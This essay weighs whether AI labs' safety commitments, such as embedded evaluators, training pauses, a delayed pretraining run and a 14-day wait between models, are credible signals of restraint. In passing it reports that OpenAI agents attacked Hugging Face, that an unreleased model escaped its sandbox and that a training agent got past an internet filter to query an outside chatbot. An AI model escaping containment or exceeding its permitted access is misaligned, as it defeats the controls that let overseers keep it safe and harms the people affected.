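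Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise that day. The two companies then gave evaluators different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays TechCrunch's account of the conditions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and press reports.

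| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely with approved staff; OpenAI must know before serious talks with others |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't block a report but can ask for cuts in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for cuts of confidential information, and must confirm what staff said unless Apollo can prove it independently |
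| Explaining the limits in public | Allowed | Allowed |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an even shorter stay of six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that he is glad OpenAI let credible evaluators in when nobody was forcing it to, but that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

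Anthropic's version has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out anything that might speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a heavily redacted report does little to show rivals when a company changes course, which is the benefit Fudenberg and Koh saw in embedded evaluators. The findings that rivals did see were hardly reassuring, since METR estimated, according to Tech Trenches, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

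The pledge was probably a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it seemed. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and according to Tech Trenches, its latest assessment began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. That fear would weaken outside evaluation whatever the reason for the dismissals.

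A public pledge constrains a company only if breaking it would harm the company. OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised, and the visible penalty so far has been criticism from people who were already watching closely.

### Why OpenAI matched the pledge

Altman used Amodei's phrase "employee-like access" on the day Amodei published it. OpenAI might have promised evaluators access eventually, but probably not on that day and in those words, so Anthropic's pledge very likely prompted OpenAI's announcement.

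The pledge's effect on OpenAI is harder to establish. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was then facing resignations, warnings from former researchers and the aftermath of the July attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman himself said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

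On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord came too late to explain Altman's promise, but it may explain how OpenAI followed up. OpenAI's November announcement cites the accord, which requires less than Altman promised, and the announcement omits his pledge, according to Mowshowitz. California had also just sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced the company to act.

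As an invented example, suppose OpenAI was 90% likely to admit evaluators by November if Anthropic's pledge influenced it, and 60% likely to do so because of the other pressures if the pledge had no influence. Someone who began with even odds that the pledge mattered should raise that probability only to 60% after OpenAI admitted evaluators.

Even if Anthropic did cause the match, it may not have done so through signalling. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains his "Race to the Top" mainly through recruiting. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. A company that copies a practice to stop losing recruits doesn't have to believe anything about Anthropic's intentions, and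 it has a reason to copy only the parts recruits notice. The evidence that recruiting has this effect is Amodei's own recollection, and Mowshowitz suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's training pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also moved resources to safety. In late September it again paused work on its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India) reported that month that an agent in training had got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot.

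OpenAI wrote on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it had acted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying.

The lost weeks are a sunk cost, but a lab that planned to race would have paused too, because a model that breaks out of its test environment can ruin the training run, damage other companies and bring lawsuits. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI takes such failures seriously, but they are little evidence of whether it would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui reported that demand for the model had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training during a shortage can free chips for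 paying customers, so OpenAI may have given up less in the September pause than it appeared to.

Anthropic was responding mostly to the accident. Amodei said that AI's growing part in building the next AI and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him to slow down. He urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to them. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

### Anthropic's delayed model

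Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and to improve its alignment. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow, while small-scale research continued.

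If there really was no incident, the delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But a developer trying to win the race would also want to stop rivals from stealing its weights, so only part of the delay counts as a sacrifice.

Estimates of how much Anthropic's six-week training delay matters differ widely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both may be right, because a company can start one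 model six weeks late and lose little time overall if its research continues. A rival worried about who reaches the most dangerous systems first should care more about Lifland's estimate.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the work in progress, so Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The objection is fair, but the post also gives the best reason to believe Anthropic. The company had already told investors, in the risks section of its 26 October share prospectus, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. METR could perhaps confirm the delay from inside.

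The same post describes the commercial timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. The company had released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, so the products that would bring in money that quarter were out before the listing. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless. If the delay improved Anthropic's reputation with investors or customers, that offset some of the delay's cost.

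The earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June may have set the company back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting, though this is also the company's own estimate.

Rivals have had little time to respond to the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have been preparing them for months, so they are poor evidence of how it reacted to Anthropic's news. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records Hassabis's support for the September essay. The new models suggest that this support did not stop Google's releases, though Anthropic had not stopped its own either.

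OpenAI published its statement on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, so it was hardly a reply. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, so for now it is only an announcement.

### Fourteen days between models

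Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Safety work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Global News attributes the difference in length to pressure from investors.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The legal version would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost absurdly short and thinks the companies should stop altogether.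 If six more generations of Claude lie ahead, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to twelve weeks.

The rule resembles an instalment cost because it burdens Anthropic each time the company trains a new frontier model. But Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks compliance. Anthropic could also end the experiment at any time.

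Musk, who heads xAI, had suggested a different kind of restraint in September. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse, but it could make a race harder to stop because rivals would take longer to see new systems. Anthropic's pause on general releases has the same drawback unless its evaluators report what the company is holding back.

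### Sunk costs, commitments and announcements

| Act | What it cost | Who can check it | Can the company reverse it? | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to slow down if everyone does | Nothing | Nobody, until the others stop | Yes | Made similar offers |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Some secrecy and control over bad news | METR, whose reports Anthropic can cut | Yes, but people would notice | OpenAI promised the same and gave narrower access |
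| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of training | Mainly OpenAI | It chose when to resume, but the weeks are gone | Anthropic cited the Hugging Face attack and called for a slower pace |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | At least six weeks on one model | Anthropic, perhaps METR | It chooses when to start, but the weeks are gone | Too early to tell |
| The 14-day wait | A short delay with each frontier model | Anthropic, perhaps METR | Yes | Too early to tell |

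The pauses and the delay are sunk costs, and rivals can't tell whether they were large enough to deter a company intent on racing. Having outside evaluators on site comes closest to a commitment because it makes racing in secret harder. The 14-day wait could also become a commitment if a law enforced it. Such a law would bind rivals too, and the last condition on the checklist for safety investments was that rivals prefer restraint.

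### Governments

A leading company gives up little by calling for such a law, and may profit from it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, argued in response to Amodei that rules written around the richest laboratories would let them shut others out. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much milder than what Amodei's essay proposed. It would have allowed a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

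Governments have so far been less receptive than companies. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

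Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be a far greater sacrifice than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done, and the chance to resume would limit the loss if China did not respond. But China could keep any ground it gained during the pause, and the signal would work only if its leaders believed that an American government that talks of winning had changed its mind.
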